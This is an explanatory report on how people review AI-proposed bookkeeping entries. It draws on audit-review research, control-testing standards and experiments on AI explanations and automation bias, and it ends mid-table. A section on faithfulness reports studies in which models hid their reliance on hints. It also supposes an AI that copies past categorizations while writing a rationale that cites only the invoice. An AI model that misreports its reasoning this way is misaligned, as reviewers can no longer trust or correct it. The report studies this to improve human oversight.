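A payment in the wrong account is most like a classification error, so this result gives little reason to expect that more rechecking would improve approvals. One possible explanation is that reviewers tend to make the same judgment when they repeat a step with the same information. A reviewer who rechecked the printer purchase knowing only the shop's name would choose "office supplies" again.

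Reviewers who knew the preparer found more conclusion errors, but only when the task was complex. They may have known which parts of the work to distrust. A bookkeeper who has used the same AI for a year could similarly learn that it handles rent well and loan repayments badly, at least until the vendor changes the model.

Familiarity can also make reviewers lenient. Compliance Week reported an experiment by Vicky Hoffman and Michele Frank, who asked nearly 120 managers and senior managers from the Big Four accounting firms whether they agreed with an audit team's decision about a $1.2 million inventory writedown. The researchers concluded that reviewers sometimes give their teams the benefit of the doubt even when they try not to. In *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005), auditors tailored their work to their reviewer's preferences but were less aware that their subordinates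 did the same for them.

In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, seniors whose review comments were more useful for teaching the preparer also found more of the seeded errors and took longer over the review. Two former audit managers, by then doctoral candidates, rated the comments for how much they would help the preparer develop. The researchers did not assign anyone to coach, so conscientious reviewers may simply do more of everything. But they did vary whether the preparer was likely to return the following year. Seniors who expected to work with the preparer again saw more personal benefit in coaching, and those who saw more benefit tended to write better comments. Products that learn from a reviewer's corrections give bookkeepers a similar reason to write careful comments, if the bookkeepers believe the software will use them.

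According to Gold and colleagues, considerable research shows that auditors do better work when they know somebody will review it. The prospect of a workpaper review therefore prevents some errors. This benefit probably disappears when an AI model prepares the entries, because it has no performance appraisal. A person approving its entries can reduce errors only by finding them or by making corrections that the software learns from.

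### Reviewers overestimate what they have caught

A reviewer who finds half the errors could still be useful if they knew which of their judgments were reliable, because they could sign off on those and ask for help with the rest. Researchers examine this by measuring calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If reviewers say they are 90% sure of each of 100 judgments and 70 are correct, they are overconfident.

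*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (Harding, Hughes and Trotman, 2005) found that audit reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about workpaper errors. Their overconfidence did not differ between staff and senior auditors or between types of error. Senior auditors did better on conceptual errors in the earlier experiment, but they were evidently no better at recognizing when they were wrong.

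Auditors may miss some errors because they misremember the evidence. Ballou describes a 1989 study by Cindy Moeckel and David Plumlee, who tested how well auditors recognized evidence from workpapers they had already reviewed. The auditors were often as confident when they mistook their own inferences for evidence as when they remembered correctly. In bookkeeping, a reviewer might "remember" a receipt for office supplies that they had only assumed existed.

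In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, seniors with more months in auditing or more general reviewing experience found more of the seeded errors, but those who had previously reviewed this type of workpaper found fewer. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the task may have made them overconfident. This finding comes from a supplementary analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it matters for bookkeeping, where one person may approve the same vendors every month for years.

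The number of errors recorded also depends on whether reviewers report the ones they notice. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a scenario in which they discovered an error in the workpapers after the detailed review. The error suggested a serious mistake in the client's financial statements. The auditors were more willing to report it if their office treated errors as something to learn from than if it blamed people for them. They were also more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones.

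Auditors were reluctant to expose a colleague only in the offices that blamed people. Bookkeepers don't have to protect software, so they may find it easier to flag an AI's error. An error that they approved last month may be harder to flag, because doing so means admitting to a poor review. However, the type of office made no difference to the auditors' willingness to report their own errors.

### When a review counts as a working control

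If reviewers can't reliably judge their own reviews, someone else needs a way to do it. Auditors of public companies have to do this routinely because they give an opinion on a company's internal control, the procedures that keep its financial reports accurate. In the United States, they follow *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these audits. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026, leave the standard's paragraphs on testing controls unchanged. A small design studio is not subject to the standard, but its tests apply well to an approval step.

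Auditors must consider whether a control would work if people followed it and whether it works in practice. In each case, the person performing the control must have the competence and authority to do so effectively. A small business owner has full authority over the books but may not know that a loan repayment includes interest. A junior bookkeeper may know this but feel unable to delay the month-end close to find the lender's statement.

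The review must also be precise enough to catch errors of the size that matters. AS 2201 distinguishes broad controls, which might reveal that a lower-level check has broken down, from controls precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement by themselves. Suppose the studio's owner looks at the monthly total for each account instead of approving individual entries. A $4,300 printer will stand out in office supplies if that account is normally $600 a month, but an extra $310 for hosting may go unnoticed in software subscriptions that normally cost $2,500.

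The standard concerns material misstatements, which are errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the financial statements. A year of misclassified hosting payments could be well below that size and still mislead the owner about which services make money. A business that wants accurate monthly figures therefore needs a more precise review than its auditor would require.

According to an article in CFO, areas with a high risk of material misstatement often need more precise reviews, but opinions vary widely on how detailed a review must be.

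AS 2201 ranks four ways an auditor can test a control, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking people about it, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing it again independently. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. A signature or an approval log counts as a document, but it doesn't show which receipts the reviewer opened or what would have made them reject an entry.

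An auditor could repeat the approval step by taking a sample of approved entries, obtaining the receipts and working out the right account for each without looking at the AI's proposal. This is much better evidence, but the sample has to be fairly large. If 3% of the AI's entries are wrong, 100 approved entries will contain about three errors when the reviewer reads nothing, and one or two when the reviewer catches half. With numbers that small, chance could easily hide the difference between a useless review and an average one.

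A record without known errors doesn't show that a review is adequate either. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether the company's controls could reasonably fail to catch a misstatement and on how large it might be, not on whether one has happened. The standard allows for occasional lapses in an effective control and sets no minimum detection rate. Still, a review that missed half of the errors would be hard to defend as the only protection against a material misstatement.

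AS 2201, which the PCAOB adopted in 2007, also treats automated controls as generally less risky than controls that rely on an individual, as long as the company's overall controls over its computer systems work. This reasoning suits a fixed rule, such as one that blocks a second payment of the same invoice, because the rule behaves the same way every time. It suits an AI model less well, because the models in the APEX-Accounting tests varied so much from one attempt to the next.

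Reviews of broader figures, which accountants call management review controls, can also miss errors. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines them as reviews of aggregated information or estimates, by knowledgeable people, that are precise enough to detect misstatements. One example is the variance analysis at a month-end close. Such a review typically relies on complete and accurate underlying data, so it misses an error that appears in both of the months being compared, as with the studio's hosting payments.

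The Journal of Accountancy reported that the PCAOB's Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 covered how auditors should test these reviews. Gold and colleagues cite PCAOB inspection reports as evidence that errors remain in workpapers after audit firms have reviewed them. Companies seem to have a similar problem with AI output. In a survey covered in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives reported that AI errors had reached the board or people outside the company.

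Companies complain that auditors now want too much evidence. Fogarty and colleagues conducted 32 interviews at eight public companies and with those companies' auditors. The companies' staff often believed that they had to document every detail of the data, discussions and reasoning behind a review. They felt that each new document led to more questions but did little to improve the control, and many blamed the PCAOB's inspections. The study gives one side of the dispute, because the researchers did not interview any inspectors and an organization affiliated with financial executives helped fund the work.

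The complaint is partly valid for bookkeeping. A reviewer who had to write a paragraph about each of 2,000 entries would have less time to look at the entries. Software could collect more useful evidence by recording which receipts the reviewer opened, how long they spent on each entry and what they changed. An auditor could then see whether the reviewer had opened the receipt for the printer before approving the purchase as office supplies.

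## What a written rationale does to an approval decision

Suppose the design studio pays a computer supplier $4,800 for a server, and the AI debits the payment to office supplies. The server belongs in the equipment account for the same reason the printer does. The table shows three rationales the AI might write for this wrong entry.

| Rationale | What it adds to the screen |
|---|---|
| "Office supplies, because this is a purchase of supplies for the office" | Nothing |
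| "Office supplies, because you used this category for your last nine payments to this supplier" | How the studio treated earlier purchases |
| "Office supplies, because the invoice lists one rack server at $4,800" | What the studio bought |

Only the invoice line lets the reviewer find the error without leaving the screen, though the reviewer still has to know that a server is equipment. An AI that reads "rack server" and still chooses office supplies is making much the same kind of mistake as the models in the APEX-Accounting tests, which usually failed by finding the right documents and misapplying them.

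The sentence about past payments has the same weakness as the printer's rationale. If the nine earlier payments were for cables and keyboards, the software would write the same sentence for another keyboard as for a server. The reviewer would learn more if the sentence also gave the earlier amounts, because $4,800 would stand out against a history of $40 to $200.

A rationale can help a reviewer find errors only if it tends to read differently beside a wrong entry than beside a right one. Suppose 60 of 2,000 entries in office supplies are wrong. If a sentence about past payments appears beside 70% of both the right and the wrong entries, an entry with that sentence has a 3% chance of being wrong, the same as before the reviewer read it. Now suppose an invoice line naming a piece of equipment appears beside half of the wrong entries and, because the studio may expense very cheap equipment,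 1% of the right ones. The line then appears beside 30 wrong entries and about 19 right ones, so an entry with it is wrong about 61% of the time. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning applies to any rationale.

An invoice line helps reviewers only if it comes from the right invoice. In the FinBalance tests, models often chose the right account and amount but cited the wrong documents, so reviewers also need a quick way to open the invoice itself.

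### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how a model reached its answer. Some labels in accounting software can be faithful by design. When Xero labels a transaction "Rule", the software can simply record that it applied a rule. A language model's written reason is not faithful by design, because the model generates it the same way it generates the answer, by producing likely text.

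*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives three reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own answers. The model has no access to the internal process that generated its answer. Asking for an explanation may change the answer. And the model may give a coherent but misleading reason because of bias, invention or a tendency to please the user.

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so one common test is to slip a hint toward a particular answer into the question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the stated reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of the cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. In bookkeeping, past categorization could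 act like a hint. An AI might copy last month's account for a supplier, then write a rationale that mentions only the invoice.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests that Lanham and colleagues developed. In one, the model answers without any reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. Another replaces the reasoning with meaningless text to see whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the results as evidence that stated reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

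Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without written reasoning, though that comparison tested only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models can go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on one. On this evidence, the reasons given for easy entries probably deserve the least trust. A model can choose an account for a familiar supplier in one step, with little need for written reasoning. Working out an accrual takes several steps, so the written steps are more likely to affect the answer.

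How well a rationale is written is a poor guide to its faithfulness. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models did better on this test, unlike the earlier ones, which suggests that they were better at identifying which evidence mattered. But a prompt built around rationales made the edits less faithful, even though they were smaller and closer to what humans would choose. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write one, and isn't evidence of where the decision came from.

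An accounting firm could run a similar test on its own software. Suppose the AI proposes the office supplies account "because the invoice lists printer cables". The firm could replace the cables with a server in a copy of the invoice and run the entry again. If the AI still proposes office supplies, the invoice line probably did not determine the account.

For a single approval, though, faithfulness matters less than it may seem. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call it "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide with an AI's help, and argue that the explanation should help them verify the answer. In the server example, the invoice line exposes the error even if the AI ignored the invoice, while "you used this category before" may accurately describe how the AI went wrong and still hide the mistake.

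A rationale's faithfulness matters more when a reviewer wants to stop an error from recurring. If the AI copied the studio's hosting payments from past entries but its rationale refers to the invoice, the reviewer may correct how the AI reads the invoice and leave the faulty rule in place.

### How the form of a reason affects auditors

Auditors write the reasons for their conclusions in justification memos, and a memo's form can affect both the person who writes it and the person who reviews it. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) gave auditors a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud. They asked the auditors to judge how well the client's control environment, meaning its general attitude and arrangements for preventing misconduct, would prevent fraud.

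The researchers compared three forms of memo. In a supporting memo, the auditor argues for the conclusion; in a balanced memo, the auditor covers both sides; and in a component memo, the auditor gives the important positive and negative evidence on each part of the task. Auditors who used the component memo thought the client's controls were more likely to prevent fraud than the other groups did. The form of the memo also changed the reviewers' judgments.

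The likely explanation is that most of the evidence about the client was positive, so going through it part by part led the auditors to focus on more of the good signs, even though the client had experienced fraud. A wrong ledger entry has a similar mix. In the server entry, the supplier, amount, date and bank account are correct and only the ledger account is wrong, so a rationale that covers every field would contain four reassuring points and one bad one. This comparison is an inference, because judging a client's controls is a much broader task than checking an entry.

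*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested how auditors respond to an AI's reasons. In the study, 98 audit managers with an average of about seven years' experience assessed an invented insurance company's reserve, the amount it sets aside for claims. The company put the reserve at $560 million. A specialist at the audit firm put it at $588 million, mainly because the specialist expected people to travel more and so have more accidents. The managers read the specialist's memo and proposed an adjustment to the reserve. A larger adjustment meant they relied more on the specialist.

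Some managers believed the specialist was a group of human experts, and others believed it was an AI system. The researchers also gave some managers a brief outline of the specialist's method and gave others the same outline plus the specific factors behind the travel forecast. The table shows the average adjustment.

| Specialist | Brief explanation | More specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |
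| Human experts | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |

Managers given the brief explanation relied much less on the AI than on the humans, although both gave the same estimate. The extra detail raised reliance on the AI and lowered it on the humans, nearly closing the gap. The overall pattern is statistically clear, although neither change is by itself. Commerford and Holman suggest that auditors with little information judged the estimate by its source, trusting a human expert and discounting a machine.

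The experiment measured reliance, so it doesn't show whether the managers would have noticed a mistake in the memo. For bookkeeping, it suggests that a more detailed rationale would lead to more approvals. That would save time when the entry is right, but it could also lead reviewers to approve wrong entries.

### Experiments with and without explanations

Testing whether reasons help people catch errors requires comparing the same AI output with and without the reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The setting was MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises and needed to screen entries for a global health competition. In the study, 228 people made 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions on 48 of the entries. The evaluators saw either no AI recommendation, a recommendation from GPT-4,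 or a GPT-4 recommendation with written reasons.

In an earlier version of the research, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, evaluators who could not see the AI's recommendation matched it 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% among those who saw the recommendation without reasons and 75% among those who also saw reasons, so most of the increase came from the recommendation itself.

When the AI recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reader, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. This effect was similar for experts and non-experts. Giving reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were objective, such as the lack of a prototype.

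Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Adding reasons to the AI's recommendation made evaluators comply more but did not improve their decisions. If the same happens in bookkeeping, rationales would have the most influence on conceptual questions, which a reviewer can't settle by comparing two figures.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen its reasons. Careful reading may make people more critical, or people who already disagreed may have looked for support.

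A smaller experiment measured the effects on wrong and right answers separately. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. They chose problems that the participants would understand but mostly could not solve, and made sure that half of the answers were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers. The table restates the results as a detection rate and a false alarm rate (the share of right answers that people rejected).

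| What people saw with the answer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53.1% | 32.3% |

The one-sided argument is closest to a bookkeeping rationale. People who read it accepted more answers than people who read nothing, so they raised far fewer false alarms but also detected slightly fewer errors. People who read arguments both for and against detected the highest share of errors.

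Each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points in detection could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the summary also improved both rates a little. The drop in false alarms with the one-sided argument is larger and so less likely to be chance.

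Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation. A software company that asks customers whether they like its rationales may therefore learn little about how many errors those customers catch.

A larger experiment supports the view that explanations increase acceptance in general. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that a link to the invoice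 would help a bookkeeping reviewer more than another sentence of reasoning, although an earlier study found that people rarely click source links.

Reviewers may follow an AI's errors even when they have the evidence to catch them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an AI's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, people who saw explanations stayed closer to them than people who did not, although everyone could have checked the scores against the CVs.

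Results may differ between studies partly because the reviewers differ. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1% if they saw a written explanation and by 14.6% if they saw only its answer. Doctors were much harder to mislead. Explanations did not make doctors significantly more accurate than the answer alone did, but doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better. By analogy, a poor rationale would be more likely to mislead a studio owner with no accounting training than an experienced bookkeeper.

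The effect of an explanation also depends on the kind of error. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge an algorithm's decisions on loan applications. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed. Everyone received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation is better than none. An overview of all the data available to the algorithm helped people challenge flawed logic, such as ignoring a relevant fact, but made them worse at spotting incorrect data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in their judgments, even though those judgments were worse on average.

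A rationale that lists every field might have the same mixed effect. It could help a reviewer notice that the AI had ignored the invoice, but make a wrong date harder to spot among the other details.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with help from an AI. Explanations that made the AI seem more transparent were directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But they also led people to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and those beliefs were associated with more such switches. The researchers inferred these separate paths statistically, so the findings are less certain than those from a simple comparison between groups.

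Explanations from people seem to help more. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) paid people to record the reasoning behind their answers to 15 financial questions, then let others hear either the answer alone or the answer with its explanation. Among listeners who started with a wrong answer and heard a right one, explanations raised the share who switched from 42.8% to 55.8%. Among those who started with a right answer and heard a wrong one, about 23% switched with or without an explanation.

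This happened because people who were wrong usually explained themselves badly. In these cases, 55.8% of the explanations for right answers contained a sound argument, compared with 4.7% of those for wrong answers. The explanations for right answers were also more detailed, and Graeber and colleagues attribute about 60% of the asymmetry to that detail. A language model can write a detailed, orderly rationale for right and wrong answers alike, so a reviewer used to judging colleagues by the quality of their explanations may lose a useful clue.

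### When explanations make checking cheaper

Other researchers argue that explanations can reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer that one could have caught. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, rather than accepting it simply because it comes with an explanation. Most explanations in earlier experiments took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. An explanation that made checking much easier should therefore lead to more checking and fewer accepted errors.

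Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of bookkeeping entries are wrong, catching an error is worth $20 to the business, and a reviewer's time costs $40 an hour. If a check always finds the error, checking an entry is worth 60 cents on average, or 54 seconds of the reviewer's time. Reading an invoice line on the screen is worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds. Finding the invoice in somebody's email might take five minutes, with or without the rationale about past payments, so a reviewer who thinks this way will approve the entry without looking for the invoice.

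Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the argument in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

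The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The explanation saved the most work in the largest mazes, because solving a large maze alone takes much more effort than following a line.

The researchers then gave other participants the same path as written directions, such as "left, left, up". The directions contained everything needed to check the answer, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They worked no better than showing the AI's answer alone. When the path instead turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. That group is too small to establish a rate of zero, but the difference between explanations that are easy to check and those that take work is consistent across the studies.

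In the fourth study, participants earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they relied less on wrong answers when the reward was higher. This is hard to explain if over-reliance is just a fixed human bias. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Fok and Weld compare 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. Their standard is demanding, because a person and an AI working together must do better than either one alone. The teams met it in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. They met it in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The five verifiable tasks included a trivia quiz and answering questions from Wikipedia, where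 a quoted passage can settle the answer.

The pattern is striking, but it depends heavily on which explanations Fok and Weld classified as allowing verification, and they did so after the results were known. One of the five successes is the maze research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent. The written directions in the mazes also show that the theory needs more than evidence that people can check an explanation in principle.

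Research with real transaction reviewers is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which fraud experts reviewed real data and popular general-purpose explanation methods were ineffective. Such methods typically show which features influenced a model's score, not whether a payment was fraudulent.

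People may also neglect explanations that would help them. In the lending experiments in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations even when these added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. So in products where reviewers have to click to see the rationale, few clicks don't prove that the rationales are useless.

Together, these experiments suggest that a rationale should add little for a train ticket in the studio's books, because the vendor's name already shows which account it belongs in. A rationale should help with the server if it shows the invoice line, and with a duplicate if it shows the other entry beside the new one. It can't help with an omission, because there is no entry to explain. If a payment has no receipt, a well-written reason would make the reviewer more comfortable approving it, but the payment would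 be no easier to check.

The mazes were a favorable setting for this argument. Anyone can see that a line goes through a wall, but only someone who knows the accounting rule will see that a server doesn't belong in office supplies. The researchers also made sure that every explanation was accurate, whereas an AI may cite the wrong invoice. And the participants saw a wrong answer about one time in five, far more often than most bookkeepers would, which probably kept them alert. Studies of people accepting AI suggestions without rationales suggest that the frequency of errors matters a good deal.

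### No direct test with bookkeepers

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how many errors accountants or bookkeepers catch when approving AI-proposed entries with and without rationales. The effect of a rationale on their detection rate is therefore unknown, and any figure for it would be a guess based on other tasks.

The closest field research is by Choi and Xie, whose study of accounting firms found the 7.5-day reduction in monthly closing time. The registration of their trial, *Human + AI in Accounting*, describes introducing AI to randomly chosen accountants at different times. This design compares accountants with and without AI, and the registration lists no comparison of AI with and without rationales. In a related paid experiment, participants with AI categorized accounts faster and more accurately than those without, but that result doesn't isolate the effect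 of a rationale either.

A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on this research reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence fell, while junior staff more often accepted its output at face value, even when it was marked as uncertain. If junior staff overlook a plain warning, they may also overlook a subtler clue in a rationale, though nobody has tested this.

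Some newer work is related to the question but doesn't answer it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a checkpoint at which an accountant reviews an AI's contribution. The system would record who supplied an estimate, which source supports each important claim, what the accountant challenged and why the final conclusion followed. But the paper states that its results don't show that people perform this verification well, and that software can require all these fields without improving anyone's judgment. Gonzalez and Amo describe an experiment on explanations in financial fraud detection, but it measures trust in the AI, and they have not yet reported results.

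A direct test would need a fairly large number of errors. If a rationale changed the detection rate from 50% to 40%, reviewers would need to judge about 385 wrong entries with rationales and another 385 without to give researchers an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At a realistic error rate of 3%, that means almost 13,000 entries in each group, and more if some reviewers are much better than others. Researchers could plant more errors to reduce the number of entries needed, but reviewers would then meet mistakes more often than in ordinary books. Both groups would also need the same access to receipts, since otherwise the test would mix up the effect of a written reason with the effect of seeing what the studio bought.

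## How reviewers behave when most entries are correct

At an error rate of 3%, a reviewer sees about 32 correct entries for every wrong one. People in many of the experiments above saw errors far more often. A bookkeeper may approve several error-free pages and then have to notice an error on the next one.

### Rare errors and long sessions

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when one was present half of the time, and 30% when one was present only 1% of the time. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

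Other researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, luggage scans, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and calls it stubborn. *The message matters* reports that radiologists miss an estimated 20–40% of cancers at the first reading in breast screening, and that research in a clinic identified rarity as one cause.

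An error rate of 3% is much closer to Wolfe's rare condition than to his common one. His percentages don't carry over directly, though, because an airport screener knows what a knife looks like, while a printer recorded as office supplies looks like a correct entry unless the reviewer knows what the studio bought. Reviewers would therefore miss some errors because they lack information, and more because errors are rare.

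One explanation is that people become less willing to report a target when they expect few of them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled earlier experiments to study this change in people's criterion, or how suspicious something has to look before they report it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates the criterion from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else. A reviewer who raises their criterion can miss more errors, and will flag fewer correct entries, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

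Suppose each entry gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, on a scale where correct entries average 0 and wrong ones average 3. Both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some correct entries look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags every entry above a cutoff. If a missed error and a false alarm count equally, the cutoff that produces the fewest mistakes is

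cutoff = 3/2 + ln((1 − q)/q)/3

where ln is the natural logarithm and q is the error rate. When half of the entries are wrong, the best cutoff is 1.5, and the reviewer misses 7% of the errors and flags 7% of the correct entries. When 3% are wrong, the best cutoff rises to 2.66. The reviewer then misses 37% of the errors and flags only 0.4% of the correct entries.

In a month with 2,000 entries and 60 errors, a reviewer using the higher cutoff would miss about 22 errors and raise about 8 false alarms. A reviewer who kept the cutoff at 1.5 would miss only 4 errors but raise 130 false alarms. Missing more errors when they are rare can therefore be sensible, as long as a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error. In bookkeeping, a false alarm may take only a few minutes to check against a receipt. If a missed error does more harm than that, the reviewer should flag more entries than the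 higher cutoff allows.

Another explanation is that reviewers' attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. On this account, the reviewer looks at the printer entry and approves it without taking it in, rather than weighing missed errors against false alarms.

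Detection also falls as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the classic experiment, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes declines in detection as well documented, both for longer sessions and for rarer signals.

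The double jump in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, whereas a ledger entry stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. Bookkeepers can also take breaks. The vigilance decrement probably matters little to a studio owner who reviews 40 entries on a Friday. It could matter a good deal to a bookkeeper who leaves 2,000 entries until the close, because reviewing them would take more than eight hours even at 15 seconds each.

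### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Fatigue and the rarity of errors would affect reviewers no matter who prepared the entries. When a machine prepares them, reviewers may also rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias that researchers first described in aviation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of the size of this bias.

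In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
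| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the drop may have come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, rather than from being misled by a wrong one. Although the three groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, they looked almost identical when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who saw only the correct cases could not have told which radiologists would catch a mistake. A manager of bookkeepers would have the same problem in a month when the AI did well.

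Results vary between tasks. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying skin images relied mainly on their own judgment. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty, which fits the evidence that auditors find more errors in industries they know.

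Over-reliance can also mean failing to act because the AI didn't prompt the reviewer to. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats this as a separate kind of error from following bad advice. A bookkeeper who would notice a missing December electricity bill when drafting the entries might not think of it when reviewing a finished list from the software.

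People who do check may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without any warning. They were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some made only generic checks, others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw that evidence and misread it. A bookkeeper makes a similarly generic check by confirming that the amount and date of the printer purchase match the bank feed, which doesn't show whether the purchase was assigned to the right account.

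### Checking an AI's figures against company reports

In the large experiment most like approving ledger entries, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI" for one year and one category of emissions, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. They could see the source table and the rules for deciding which figures counted on the same screen, which is more than many bookkeeping reviewers have.

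The researchers wrote the suggestions without AI, imitating errors that language models had made when extracting such figures. The table shows the share of each kind of error that people caught, along with its nearest bookkeeping equivalent.

| Error in the suggested figure | Nearest bookkeeping equivalent | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits, such as two confused digits | An amount copied wrongly | 82% |
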